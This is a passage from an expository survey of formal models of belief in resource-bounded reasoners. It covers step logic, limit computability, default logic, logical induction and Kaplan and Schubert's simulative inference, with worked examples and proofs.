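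An agent also learns less from an unfinished search than from an answer of "don't know", which at least shows that the algorithm has stopped. An observer's logic may not capture such differences. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, for example, treats both "no" and "don't know" as a lack of algorithmic knowledge, so its logic cannot distinguish them.

In practice, the agent has to decide whether more searching is worthwhile. Doyle gives the example of someone looking for a book that one of three shops has. The chance is 2/3 for the first shop and 1/6 for each of the others, which are in dangerous places. If the first shop doesn't have the book, one of the other two must, but it can still be rational to give up. Similarly, an agent can stop searching for a derivation without concluding that none exists.

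The agent can also act on a guess instead of waiting. Doyle says it should weigh the effort saved by guessing against the expected harm of being wrong. Many mistakes in reasoning are easy to correct later, but the agent should avoid guessing when even a temporary mistake would be dangerous.

An observer who wants to predict what the agent will do must therefore know when it stops deriving beliefs, as well as which rules it has. Kaplan and Schubert point out that few reasoning programs apply their rules exhaustively, and that most have a control mechanism that determines when to stop. If a deduction structure can describe such a program's answers, the structure's rules must include the effects of that mechanism. The modeller then loses the advantage of leaving the control strategy out of the description.

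## Can an agent hold a belief before its derivation has finished?

Deduction structures and belief machines give an agent one belief set for each stock of information. A model can instead give the agent a belief set at every moment of its reasoning. We can then say what the agent believes at any given moment, even if its derivation never ends.

### Step logic

In 1986, Drapkin and Perlis's *Step-Logics* proposed studying the individual steps of an agent's reasoning instead of all the conclusions it ever reaches. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics*, also by Drapkin and Perlis, objects that Konolige's closed belief sets ignore the effort of deduction. It describes two agents who must find out whether a conclusion is true. Each could derive it, and each works out that the other could too. Each then assumes that the other must already have derived it, so neither derives it.

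A step logic has a language, rules and observations. Observations are sentences that the agent receives from outside at particular steps. The agent has no beliefs at step 0. At each later step, it draws every conclusion that follows from the previous step's beliefs by a single use of a rule, and it adds any new observations. Suppose it observes at step 1 that Fido is a terrier, that terriers are dogs, that dogs are mammals and that mammals are animals. At step 2 it believes that Fido is a dog, at step 3 that he is a mammal, and at step 4 that he is an animal.

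The agent must have finitely many beliefs at each step, but standard systems of propositional logic have infinitely many axioms. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) therefore give their simplest agent its axioms gradually. An axiom arrives at step i only if it has fewer than i connectives and uses only basic statements numbered below i. For example, "if P₀, then if P₀ then P₀" has two connectives, so it arrives at step 3.

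### An agent that changes its mind

The most elaborate step logic, SL7, lets the agent reason about time and about its own beliefs. The agent has a belief about which step it is on, and it updates this belief at every step. It can also note that it lacked some belief, but only one step later, because adding the note to the beliefs it was examining would change them. It considers only sentences that occurred within its beliefs at the earlier step, since there would otherwise be infinitely many absent sentences to note.

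Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis illustrate this with a problem from Robert Moore, in which someone reasons, "If I had a brother, I would know it, so I have none." Suppose the agent makes three observations at step 1:

- My parents have two sons.
- If my parents have two sons, then I have a brother.
- If it is now step i, and at step i − 1 I did not believe that I had a brother, then I have no brother.

The table gives the main conclusions at each of the first five steps.

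| Step | New conclusions | Beliefs about a brother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none beyond the observations | none |
| 2 | "I have a brother" and "At step 1 I did not believe that I had a brother" | has one |
| 3 | "I have no brother" | has one and has none |
| 4 | "My beliefs at step 3 contradicted each other" | has one and has none |
| 5 | "I have a brother", derived again | has one |

At step 3, the agent applies its third observation to its note about step 1 and concludes that it has no brother, even though it has already derived that it has one. It notices the contradiction at step 4 and carries neither belief over to step 5. It can derive "I have a brother" again because the premises are still there. It cannot derive "I have no brother" again, because that would require it not to have believed at step 3 that it had a brother.

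Without the observation about two sons, the agent would conclude at step 3 that it had no brother, and would keep that belief. In ordinary first-order logic, the contradiction at step 3 would imply every sentence. SL7 limits the contradiction's effects because the agent draws only the conclusions its rules yield in one step, and no rule derives an arbitrary sentence from a contradiction.

This way of resolving contradictions does not always work. Suppose an agent observes that Fido is a terrier, that terriers are dogs, that Fido purrs, and that nothing that purrs is a dog. From step 2 on, it derives at every step both that Fido is a dog and that he is not. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis acknowledge that the agent would have to trace such a contradiction to its source. They conjecture that some powerful and natural class of step logics always regains consistency after finitely many observations.

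### Believed now, eventually or permanently

We can find out whether an agent believes a sentence at step t by running the agent for t steps and checking whether the sentence is among its beliefs. This always takes finite time if we can compute the rules and observations, even if the agent has a complete set of first-order rules. So "believed at step t" is decidable.

Whether an agent believes a sentence at some step is semidecidable, since we can run the agent until the sentence appears. For the simplest agent in step logic, the question is also decidable, because that agent eventually derives every tautology and nothing else, so a truth table gives the answer. For an agent that derives all the valid sentences of first-order logic, it is undecidable. Drapkin and Perlis accept this because they want to know what an agent can establish in a limited time, "whether that be 10 seconds, or 10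 years".

If an agent never withdraws a belief, the sentences it believes at one step or another make up the belief set that a deduction structure would give it. Step logic divides this set, which may be undecidable, into an endless series of finite parts. If the agent can withdraw beliefs, we may want to know which ones it keeps permanently. The agent above believed at step 3 that it had no brother, but no longer did at step 5. Seeing a belief appear doesn't establish that it is permanent, because the agent might withdraw it at the next step.

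What an agent believes at a given step depends on how much work fits into one step. If the agent used two rules per step, it would believe at step 3, instead of step 4, that Fido was an animal. The modeller therefore has to describe the timing and control of derivation, which Konolige could ignore because he assumed closure. Step logic later developed into active logic, and *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests a step of perhaps 0.1 seconds, to match the speed of simple human thought. A person's beliefs after a minute of reasoning would then be those at step 600.

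### Answers that change finitely often

In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) asked what happens if a decision procedure may change its answer any finite number of times. E. Mark Gold studied the same idea that year. A set is limit computable if some procedure gives a yes or no answer about each candidate at every stage, and its answer for each candidate is correct from some stage on. The procedure need not indicate when it has reached that stage.

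The halting problem has a simple solution of this kind. At stage t, a guesser runs the program for t steps and outputs "halts" if the program has stopped by then and "does not halt" otherwise. The table shows its answers about three programs.

| Stage | Halts after 3 steps | Halts after a million steps | Never halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | does not halt | does not halt | does not halt |
| 3 | halts | does not halt | does not halt |
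| 1,000,000 | halts | halts | does not halt |

The guesser changes its answer about any program at most once, and its final answer is always correct. However, the second and third programs receive the same answers until stage 1,000,000, so someone who sees only "does not halt" cannot tell whether that answer is final. As with an unfinished search for a derivation, no procedure can calculate how long to wait in every case. The same is true of any undecidable limit computable set.

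Other questions take more changes of mind. One example is whether the number of halting programs with at most n symbols is even. A guesser can count the programs it has seen halt so far and change its answer whenever another one halts. It changes its answer finitely many times for each n, but no single limit on the number of changes works for every n.

A standard result by Joseph Shoenfield, which *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) calls the Limit Lemma, is that a set is limit computable exactly if we can express membership in it both as "there is a number such that for every number..." and as "for every number there is a number such that...", each followed by a decidable condition. We can get both forms from a guesser's answers. A candidate is a member exactly if there is a stage after which every answer is yes, and also exactly if every stage is followed by a later yes.

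An agent that can change its mind can eventually satisfy totality, consistency, closure and belief in Q together, although these requirements otherwise conflict. Suppose the agent lists all arithmetical sentences. At each stage, it goes through the list and accepts each sentence unless it has found a contradiction between that sentence, Q and its choices for earlier sentences, in which case it accepts the negation. It answers every query at every stage. The first choice changes at most once. After that, the second can change at most once more, and so on, so every answer eventually settles.

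The answers the agent settles on are consistent, include Q and contain everything that follows from them. No total procedure can produce this set, but the agent's successive answers converge on it. Some of the settled answers may be false. If a program runs forever but Q does not imply this, the agent may settle on the belief that the program halts because that sentence comes early in the list.

### Believing something unless it leads to a contradiction

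An agent that uses default reasoning often has to give answers that it may later change. In Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980), an agent may use a default rule, such as the earlier one about birds, only if the conclusion is consistent with its beliefs. The agent must establish that adding the conclusion to its beliefs leads to no contradiction, but if there is no contradiction to find, the search may run forever.

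Reiter showed that default reasoning in first-order logic is in general not even semidecidable. Suppose an agent believes the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, Q, and has a default for each program P that lets it conclude "P does not halt" if this is consistent with its beliefs. If P halts, Q implies that it halts, so the agent cannot use the default. If P runs forever, the agent can use the default, because the conclusion is true of the natural numbers, as are the axioms of Q and all the other conclusions that the defaults allow. The agent therefore believes "P does not halt" exactly when P runs forever. A procedure that could confirm each of the agent's beliefs would confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

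The philosopher John Pollock responded by designing a reasoner that can be interrupted at any time. It adopts conclusions before it has finished looking for reasons against them, and withdraws them if it finds such reasons. If it has to act, it uses the beliefs it has at that moment. Pollock distinguished beliefs that are justified by the reasoning done so far from conclusions that are warranted, which the reasoner would eventually adopt and never withdraw if it could reason forever.

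If an agent has finitely many defaults and considers them in a fixed order, its beliefs always settle. It accepts each default conclusion until it finds a contradiction with its base beliefs and the conclusions it accepted earlier in the order. When it rejects a conclusion, it reconsiders the later ones, since some may have conflicted only with the one it just rejected. With n defaults, the list of accepted conclusions can change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times. After the last change, the agent only has to search for ordinary derivations from a fixed set of sentences.

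An agent with infinitely many defaults may never settle on correct beliefs. Suppose that, for every program and input, the agent can believe by default that the program runs forever on that input until it sees the program halt. Now consider a program that halts on every input but takes longer on each successive one. At every stage, there are inputs on which the agent has not yet seen the program halt, so it can infer that the program runs forever on some input, even though it eventually withdraws each belief that supports this conclusion.

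No other way of guessing avoids this problem. Suppose a guesser G always settled on the correct answer to whether a program runs forever on some input. We could write a program P that, on input n, runs G on P itself and halts if G outputs yes at any stage after n. If G settles on yes, P halts on every input, so yes is wrong. If G settles on no from stage 100 on, P runs forever on input 100, so no is wrong. So no such G exists. The defaults support the belief that a program runs forever on some input exactly when that belief is true, so the beliefs they support are not limit computable.

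We can still define the correct answer by taking two limits. First we consider only inputs up to m and let the guesser run until its answer settles. Then we increase m until these settled answers stop changing too. Schubert (1974), who later developed belief machines with Kaplan, used repeated limits of this kind in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* to study how to find programs that fit a description. In *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) showed that finitely many limits are enough to obtain any function definable in the language of arithmetic. But an agent cannot form beliefs this way as it goes along, because it would have to complete the first limit before starting the second.

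### Prices as degrees of belief

The halting guesser gives the same answer about a program it has run for three steps as about one it has run for a million. We might prefer an agent that can be more or less confident. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this for logical questions, because it requires logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

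Garrabrant and colleagues instead describe an agent whose probabilities change as it reasons. The agent has access to a deductive process, which produces a finite set of sentences each day and never removes any. On day n, for example, the set might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the agent gives every sentence a probability, which serves as the price in dollars of a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

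Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day, and it is efficient if the time it takes on day n grows at most as a fixed power of n. To value a trader's holdings, we consider all assignments of true or false to sentences that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make everything proved so far true. Each assignment gives the holdings a value, and Garrabrant and colleagues call these values the trader's plausible net worth. A trader exploits the agent if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

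Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share each day. The deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. On day 9, the trader could still lose the $4.50 it has spent. By day 10, its ten shares have cost $5 and must be worth $10, so it has gained $5. By day 1,000, it has gained $500. The trader exploits the agent because its possible losses never exceed $4.50 while its gains grow without limit.

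A logical inductor is an agent that no efficient trader can exploit. This constrains even its beliefs about sentences that the deductive process will never settle. Suppose the process proves "p or q" but never proves or refutes either part. If p costs 20 cents and q costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. At least one must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that if shares paid out only when someone found a proof, prices would measure only whether sentences were provable. Shares in a sentence that was neither provable nor refutable would then be worth nothing, and so would shares in its negation.

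Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can be a logical inductor. Their program works as follows:

1. It lists all efficient traders and gives each of them limited budgets, so that none can lose more than a fixed amount.
2. It combines their trades into those of one large trader, with less weight on traders later in the list and on larger budgets. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the large trader could too.
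3. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the sentences turn out.

The large trader's total gain stays below $1 (the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on), so it cannot exploit the program. The search in step 3 always succeeds because a trader's orders must change continuously with prices. If a trader buys a share at a low price and sells it at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once.

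### How the prices settle

The price of every sentence converges. If some price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time, and could limit its possible losses by never holding more than one share.

The limiting prices satisfy the laws of probability. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, and every sentence the theory refutes has a limiting price of 0. If two sentences cannot both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices.

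A sentence that the theory doesn't refute has a limiting price above 0. Otherwise, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It could buy any number of shares for less than $1 in total, and all of them might turn out to be worth $1. By the same reasoning, a sentence that the theory doesn't prove has a limiting price below 1. So the sentences whose price tends to 1 are exactly the theorems.

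However, no procedure can calculate how long this takes. Suppose we could calculate, for each sentence and each margin, a deadline after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by alternating between two searches, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price is more than that margin below 1. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. Otherwise, its price converges to a number below 1, such as 0.7. The second search then succeeds with a margin of 0.1, because the price eventually stays below 0.9. But no procedure can decide which sentences are theorems of a consistent theory that can describe all computations.

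We could say that the agent believes a sentence on a given day if its price is at least 0.95. Since a program calculates the prices, the agent's belief set is decidable every day. But it need not be closed under logical consequence, even in the limit. If two unrelated sentences each have a limiting price of 0.96, their conjunction could have a limiting price of about 0.92, so the agent would believe each sentence but not the conjunction.

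### Predicting results before proving them

A logical inductor can become confident of a theorem long before the deductive process proves it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the deductive process needs until day 2ⁿ to prove this for input n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's day-n price for the sentence "On input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" tends to 1 as n increases. By day 30, the inductor could be almost certain about input 30, more than a billion days before the deductive process proves it.

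Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the price for that day's sentence was below 90 cents, wait for the proof, and then repeat. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never risk more than 90 cents at once. If this happened infinitely often, the trader would exploit the agent. The same result holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are. The prices tend to 0 for any such sequence of sentences that the theory refutes.

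It follows that if an efficient method produces a series of programs that all halt, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n tends to 1. The simple halting guesser can be wrong about every program in such a series. If the nth program takes 2ⁿ steps to halt, the guesser has run it for only n steps by stage n, so it still outputs "does not halt".

Programs that never halt are harder, because the theory may be unable to prove that they run forever. In that case, the price of "this program halts" stays above 0 even in the limit. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the agent learns not to expect the program to halt by any deadline we can compute. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 as n increases.

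This works because each sentence with a deadline is refutable. The theory can prove, by a trace of the program's first f(n) steps, that the program has not stopped by then. The trace may be extremely long, but the sentence is short because it can contain the definition of f instead of the number f(n), so the result about refutable sentences applies. An agent could end up assigning 10% probability to a program halting, while its probabilities that it halts by these deadlines tend to 0.

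These guarantees concern what eventually happens, so they put little constraint on a logical inductor's prices on any particular day. If we replaced all of its prices on day 23 with 0, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader could make an unlimited profit from one day's mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and acknowledge that their program uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose which questions to work on.

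A logical inductor is also less certain than the halting guesser about some true claims. The guesser settles on "does not halt" for every program that runs forever, but a logical inductor becomes certain of this only when the theory proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no agent can become certain of every true generalisation of the form "every number passes this finite check" if a program calculates its successive probabilities and they obey the laws of probability in the limit. These generalisations include every true claim that a program never halts.

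## How can an observer work out what an agent believes and does not believe?

An observer usually knows only some of an agent's beliefs and has to infer others. Kaplan and Schubert give the example of someone who knows that Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder. The observer would expect rain in her position, and so concludes that she expects it too. Using one's own reasoning to work out another agent's beliefs is called simulative inference. In *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*, Barnden relates it to the simulation theory in philosophy, which holds that people understand other minds by using their own as a model.

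The observer could instead describe the agent's rules and prove what they derive, as Konolige once proposed. Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, objects that this makes proofs too long. Suppose John needs five steps to describe each step of Mary's reasoning. If Mary's derivation has ten steps, John's proof about it has 50. An observer who describes John's proof the same way needs 250 steps, and one more layer requires 1,250. With simulation, John can predict Mary's conclusion by carrying out the ten steps himself.

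### Simulative inference

Kaplan and Schubert state simulative inference as a formal rule for belief machines, in which ASK answers queries and TELL takes in new sentences. Let B(a, φ) mean that agent a believes φ, and let TELL(S₀, φ₁, ..., φₙ) be the state of a new machine after it has received φ₁ to φₙ in turn. The rule leads from

B(a, φ₁), ..., B(a, φₙ)

to

B(a, ψ), if ASK(TELL(S₀, φ₁, ..., φₙ), ψ) = yes.

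To apply it, the observer tells a new copy of the machine the beliefs that a is known to have and asks the copy about ψ. If the copy answers yes, the observer concludes that a believes ψ.

Kaplan and Schubert assume that all agents have functionally identical machines, so their beliefs differ only because they have learned different things. Agents can still reason differently, because a machine may learn new methods of inference from what it is told.

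The agent has probably learned things that the observer has not told the copy, and these might have changed its answer. Kaplan and Schubert rule out such changes with three constraints. They call a sequence of sentences monotonically acceptable if the machine comes to believe each sentence as it receives it and never gives up a belief along the way. B·S is the belief set of a machine in state S.

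- **Closure:** As before, telling the machine something it already believes does not change its belief set. If ASK(S, φ) = yes, then B·TELL(S, φ) = B·S.
- **Finite basis:** A new machine can reach any possible belief set through some finite, monotonically acceptable sequence. For every state S there is such a sequence χ₁, ..., χₘ with B·TELL(S₀, χ₁, ..., χₘ) = B·S.
- **Commutativity:** If a sequence is monotonically acceptable in some state, so is every reordering of it, and every reordering leads to the same belief set.

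The rule is sound for every machine that meets these constraints (Theorem 1 in their paper). To prove this, suppose an agent, Ann, believes φ₁ to φₙ, and the observer's copy answers yes to ψ after receiving the same sentences.

1. By the finite basis constraint, some monotonically acceptable sequence χ₁, ..., χₘ gives a new machine the same belief set as Ann.
2. This machine believes φ₁ to φₙ, because Ann does. By the closure constraint, telling it these sentences changes none of its beliefs. The sequence χ₁, ..., χₘ, φ₁, ..., φₙ is therefore also monotonically acceptable and leads to Ann's belief set.
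3. By the commutativity constraint, the same is true of φ₁, ..., φₙ, χ₁, ..., χₘ.
4. A machine that receives the sentences in this order is in the same state as the observer's copy after φₙ, so it believes ψ. It gives up no beliefs after that, so it still believes ψ at the end, when it has Ann's belief set. Ann therefore believes ψ.

The proof works because Ann's beliefs are the same as if she had learned φ₁ to φₙ first and everything else later, without giving anything up.

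### Machines for which the rule fails

The observer needs all three constraints. Each machine in the table breaks exactly one of them and leads the observer to a false conclusion about Ann.

| Constraint broken | How the machine works | What Ann has learned | Belief the observer starts from | False conclusion about Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | It stores every sentence and applies at most two rules in a row to each | Fido is a terrier | Fido is a mammal | She believes Fido is an animal |
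| Finite basis | It initially believes that no dog bites, but gives this up permanently if it learns that Fido bites | Fido is a terrier, and Fido bites | Fido is a terrier | She believes no dog bites |
| Commutativity | It concludes that Tweety can fly if it has learned that he is a bird, unless it has also learned that he is a penguin | Tweety is a penguin, and Tweety is a bird | Tweety is a bird | She believes Tweety can fly |

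The first machine uses the earlier terrier rules with a local limit of two steps, so the observer's copy, which starts from "Fido is a mammal", can derive more than Ann can. Having TELL ignore anything the machine already believes would satisfy the closure constraint but break the commutativity constraint, because the machine would believe that Fido is an animal if it learned "mammal" before "terrier" but not in the opposite order. The observer would still make the same mistake.

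The second machine breaks the finite basis constraint because it starts out believing that no dog bites, and a monotonically acceptable sequence can never remove that belief. Kaplan and Schubert's example of a failure is a machine that forms beliefs about what it does not believe, and it also breaks this constraint.

The third machine reasons by default. It accepts "penguin" and then "bird" without giving anything up, but if "bird" comes first, it concludes that Tweety can fly and withdraws that conclusion when "penguin" follows. Kaplan and Schubert note that no machine that withdraws unsound conclusions in this way can meet both the finite basis and commutativity constraints. Kaplan's *Simulative Inference About Nonmonotonic Reasoners* (1998) develops a different form of simulative inference that is sound for some of these machines.

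### What the observer can learn from a no

If the copy answers no to ψ, the observer usually cannot conclude that Ann does not believe ψ. A copy that has been told only that Fido is a terrier will answer no to "Rex is a poodle", but Ann may have learned that Rex is a poodle. The observer could draw the conclusion only if they had told the copy everything Ann had learned, in the same order.

An answer of no is more informative when it concerns a sentence the observer has just told the copy. In negative simulative inference, the observer tells a new copy the sentences φ₁ to φₙ and then asks about each. If the copy answers no for any of them, the observer concludes that no agent can believe all of them at once. In symbols, B(a, φ₁), ..., B(a, φₙ) lead to a contradiction if ASK(TELL(S₀, φ₁, ..., φₙ), φᵢ) = no for some i.

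For example, suppose agents use truth tables to answer queries, and reject any new sentence inconsistent with what they have stored. The observer tells a copy that Fido is a terrier, that Rex is a poodle, and that either Fido is not a terrier or Rex is not a poodle. The copy rejects the third sentence and answers no when asked about it. If Ann believes the first two sentences, the observer can conclude that she does not believe the third.

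The negative rule is sound under the same three constraints (Theorem 2). Suppose some agent believes φ₁ to φₙ together. By the first three steps of the previous proof, φ₁, ..., φₙ, χ₁, ..., χₘ would be a monotonically acceptable sequence for a new machine. The machine would then accept φ₁ to φₙ without giving any of them up, so the copy would answer yes to each. If the copy answers no to any of them, then no such agent exists.

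Kaplan and Schubert say that their clause-storing machine meets all three constraints, but it breaks the commutativity constraint. As described earlier, a machine that has been told that Fido is a terrier and that Rex is a poodle gives up its belief about Fido when it is told "Fido is not a terrier or Rex is not a poodle". But if it is told that sentence first, it accepts all three sentences. When it is told that Fido is a terrier, TELL checks only whether the machine already believes that he is not. The machine doesn't believe this, because the stored disjunction does not subsume the shorter clause "Fido is not a terrier". It accepts that Rex is a poodle for the same reason.

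The order in which this machine is told sentences can change what it believes, because TELL can produce different lists of clauses from different orders. Kaplan and Schubert argue that order makes no difference because ASK ignores the order of the stored clauses, but this shows only that the same list always gives the same answers. The negative rule therefore fails for this machine. An observer who tells the copy about the two dogs first will conclude that no agent can believe all three sentences, although an agent that heard the disjunction first does believe them. This does not affect the theorem, which applies only to machines that meet the constraints.

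The positive rule still works for the clause-storing machine. Every clause in the observer's copy comes from a sentence that Ann believes, so one of Ann's stored clauses subsumes it. Ann's clause also subsumes everything the copy's clause subsumes, so Ann answers yes whenever the copy does.

An observer can also use a yes answer to show that an agent lacks a belief. In an example from Haas, John believes that Mary's phone number is 5766 but does not believe that Bill's is. If John makes simple inferences and also believed that Mary and Bill had the same number, he would believe that Bill's number was 5766. So, assuming he makes such inferences, he does not believe that they have the same number. But the observer must first learn in some other way that John does not believe Bill's number is 5766.

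### When ASK may run forever

Kaplan and Schubert prove their theorems for machines whose ASK function halts on every query. Suppose instead that ASK may run forever on some queries, and that an agent believes exactly the sentences to which ASK eventually answers yes. TELL must still always halt. The clause-storing machine's TELL function waits for answers from ASK, so it might never halt if ASK can run forever. A simpler TELL function that stores every sentence avoids this problem.

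The program that stores the axioms of Q and searches for proofs can work this way. It meets all three constraints because learning a consequence of its beliefs adds no new ones, its stored sentences form a finite basis, and their order does not affect what follows from them.

The proof of Theorem 1 still works if ASK is partial, because each step concerns belief sets, which depend only on the queries that eventually get a yes. The positive rule is therefore sound in this case too.

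The observer can apply the rule by asking a copy of the agent a question and waiting for an answer. Suppose Ann believes the axioms of Q. If the observer asks her copy whether 2 + 1 = 3, the copy finds a proof, so the observer concludes that Ann believes that 2 + 1 = 3. If the observer asks whether addition is associative, the copy searches forever, and the rule gives no conclusion about Ann. An observer with many queries should therefore alternate between them.

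Checking someone else's use of the rule also becomes harder. With a total ASK function, we can run the copy and see whether it answers yes. With a partial one, we might wait forever if they made a mistake. We can avoid this by requiring them to state how many steps the copy took to answer. We then run the copy for that many steps and reject the inference if it has not answered yes.

The negative rule is also sound, and the proof of Theorem 2 supports a stronger conclusion. If any agent believed φ₁ to φₙ together, the copy would eventually answer yes to each of them. So no such agent can exist if the copy answers no to one of them or runs forever on it. But an observer who is still waiting cannot tell whether the copy will run forever or eventually answer yes.

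For example, suppose agents are sceptical of reports that programs halt. TELL stores each report. ASK returns no if the agent has not heard the report; otherwise it runs the program and returns yes only if the program halts. An agent therefore believes exactly the true reports it has heard, regardless of their order, so all three constraints hold. If program 8 repeats the same instruction forever, no agent can believe that it halts, but the copy will never return an answer that shows this. The observer might prove that program 8 never halts by examining it, but no procedure can prove this for every program that runs forever.

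The negative rule would never apply to the proof-searching program, even if its ASK function were total, because the program accepts everything it is told, even contradictions, and quickly finds any stored sentence when queried. Partial ASK functions cause trouble for the negative rule only with machines that can reject or discard what they are told.

Suppose an observer knows everything that Ann has learned and gives a copy the same information. If the ASK function is total, the observer can use the copy to find out whether Ann believes any given sentence. If it is partial, the copy may never answer about a sentence she does not believe. To show that she doesn't believe it, the observer then needs a separate argument that no derivation exists, such as the one Konolige gave for the wise men. Haas's argument about the phone numbers still works, because it only requires the copy to answer yes.

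### Predicting what an agent will infer when it tries

Haas counts something as a belief only if the agent can find it through a quick search of memory. Anything else requires deliberate inference, so a conclusion that the agent would need ten minutes to work out is not a belief. His version of simulation therefore has the extra premise that the agent is trying to answer the question.

Suppose John believes that Mary's number is 5766 and that Bill has the same number, and he is trying to work out Bill's number. The observer derives "Bill's number is 5766" from these beliefs and records how long this takes. Haas's rule then predicts that John will reach the same conclusion within that time.

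If John knows Mary's number but the observer does not, the observer can still reason this way by calling the number C and deriving that Bill's number is C. Haas proves that a proof stays correct when such a placeholder is replaced throughout, so John can reach the corresponding conclusion with the actual number.

According to Kaplan and Schubert, Haas's method does not need the closure constraint. For example, Ann stopped at "Fido is a mammal". If she starts to wonder whether Fido is an animal, she needs to apply only one more rule to that belief. The observer makes no prediction without evidence that she is wondering about this.

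Haas presents the time estimate as an empirical assumption that the observer is not much brighter than the agent. In his example, a maths teacher's students believe the axiom of choice, which implies that every set can be well-ordered. The teacher should not expect the students to work this out just because the teacher can. The estimate can also fail between equally able reasoners, because the observer searches only the few beliefs that seem relevant, while John may have thousands of others to search through. The agent described earlier that spends both its steps on Rex would fail to conclude that Fido is a mammal even if it were wondering whether Fido was one.

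### Treating the result as a default

If an observer's reasoning is only similar to the agent's, Kaplan and Schubert recommend treating the result of a simulation as a default conclusion, as Chalupsky and Shapiro (1996) propose in *Reasoning about Incomplete Agents*. Chalupsky and Shapiro describe SIMBA, a program that handles the beliefs an artificial agent called Cassie has about other agents.

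In one example, Cassie teaches complexity theory to Oscar. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, NP is a class that contains P, and SAT is a problem in NP. Cassie believes that Oscar knows the relevant facts about these classes, including that SAT is in NP. She simulates his reasoning and infers that he believes that if P and NP are the same class, SAT is solvable in polynomial time. A few weeks later, his exam paper shows that he does not believe this.

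If simulation were an ordinary sound rule, Cassie would now believe a contradiction, from which she could derive anything. She could avoid this by giving up one of her beliefs about what Oscar knows, but his exam paper may show that he knows every premise and failed only to combine them. Chalupsky and Shapiro therefore label the result of a simulation as an assumption, which Cassie drops if it conflicts with what she has learned directly.

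Assumptions from different simulations can also conflict with one another. Chalupsky and Shapiro group them into sets that are as large as possible without leading to a contradiction, and classify Cassie's conclusions as follows:

- A conclusion is certain if it follows without any assumptions.
- It is plausible if the assumptions behind it belong to every set.
- It is possible if they belong to at least one set.
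- It is unbelievable if no set contains them all.

To form these sets exactly, Cassie would have to determine whether the assumptions are consistent, which no procedure can do in general. SIMBA requires only that the assumptions are not known to be inconsistent, and it updates the sets whenever it finds a new contradiction. Cassie can therefore act on a simulation without waiting for an endless consistency check, but she may later have to withdraw the result.

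Cassie can use this method to respond to evidence about Oscar, but not to estimate how likely he was to draw the conclusion in the first place. Before the exam, a result that took her a hundred steps to derive could be just as "plausible" as one that took a single step, even though Oscar is much more likely to have missed the longer inference.

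## Can the observer's logic be complete?

For an agent that meets Kaplan and Schubert's constraints, the simulative rules never lead an observer from true premises to a false conclusion, but they might miss conclusions that follow. Kaplan and Schubert prove that for one of the simplest total machines, meaning machines that answer every query, no set of rules proves everything that follows about the agents who use it. This holds even though the observer can test any belief of such an agent by running a copy.

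### What completeness requires

The observer's logic adds sentences of the form B(a, φ), meaning "a believes φ", to first-order logic. A model for this logic specifies which individuals exist, what the names and predicates stand for, and what state each individual's belief machine is in. The machine is the same for every individual and every model. A sentence is satisfiable if it is true in at least one model and valid if it is true in all of them. A conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every model where all the premises are true.

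- A logic's rules are **sound** if everything they prove from some premises follows from them.
- They are **complete** if they prove everything that follows.
- They are **refutation complete** if they derive a contradiction from every unsatisfiable sentence.

We also need a procedure for checking proofs, since otherwise we could make a logic complete by declaring every valid sentence an axiom. With such a procedure, the valid sentences of a complete logic are semidecidable, because we can search for a proof of each.

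An observer whose rules are refutation-complete can establish a conclusion by assuming its negation and deriving a contradiction. In the full language, refutation completeness is therefore as good as completeness for finitely many premises. In a restricted language it may be weaker, because the negation of a permitted sentence may not be permitted.

### A machine that believes only what it hears

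A machine could store every sentence it receives, answer yes to exactly those sentences, and infer nothing. It would meet all the constraints for simulative inference, and it would only need to search a finite list to answer a query.

Suppose Ann uses this machine, and let F(x) mean that x is friendly. The observer can write ∀x B(Ann, F(x)), where ∀x means "for every x". Under Kaplan and Schubert's semantics, this is true if every individual has some name under which Ann believes it to be friendly. If the world contains only Ann, Fido and Rex, and Ann has heard that each is friendly, the sentence is true. But she does not believe the general claim that everything is friendly, because she has not heard it.

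Ann can have heard only finitely many sentences, so she can believe this of everything only if finitely many things exist. The sentence therefore has finite models of every size but no infinite ones, which is impossible for a sentence of ordinary first-order logic.

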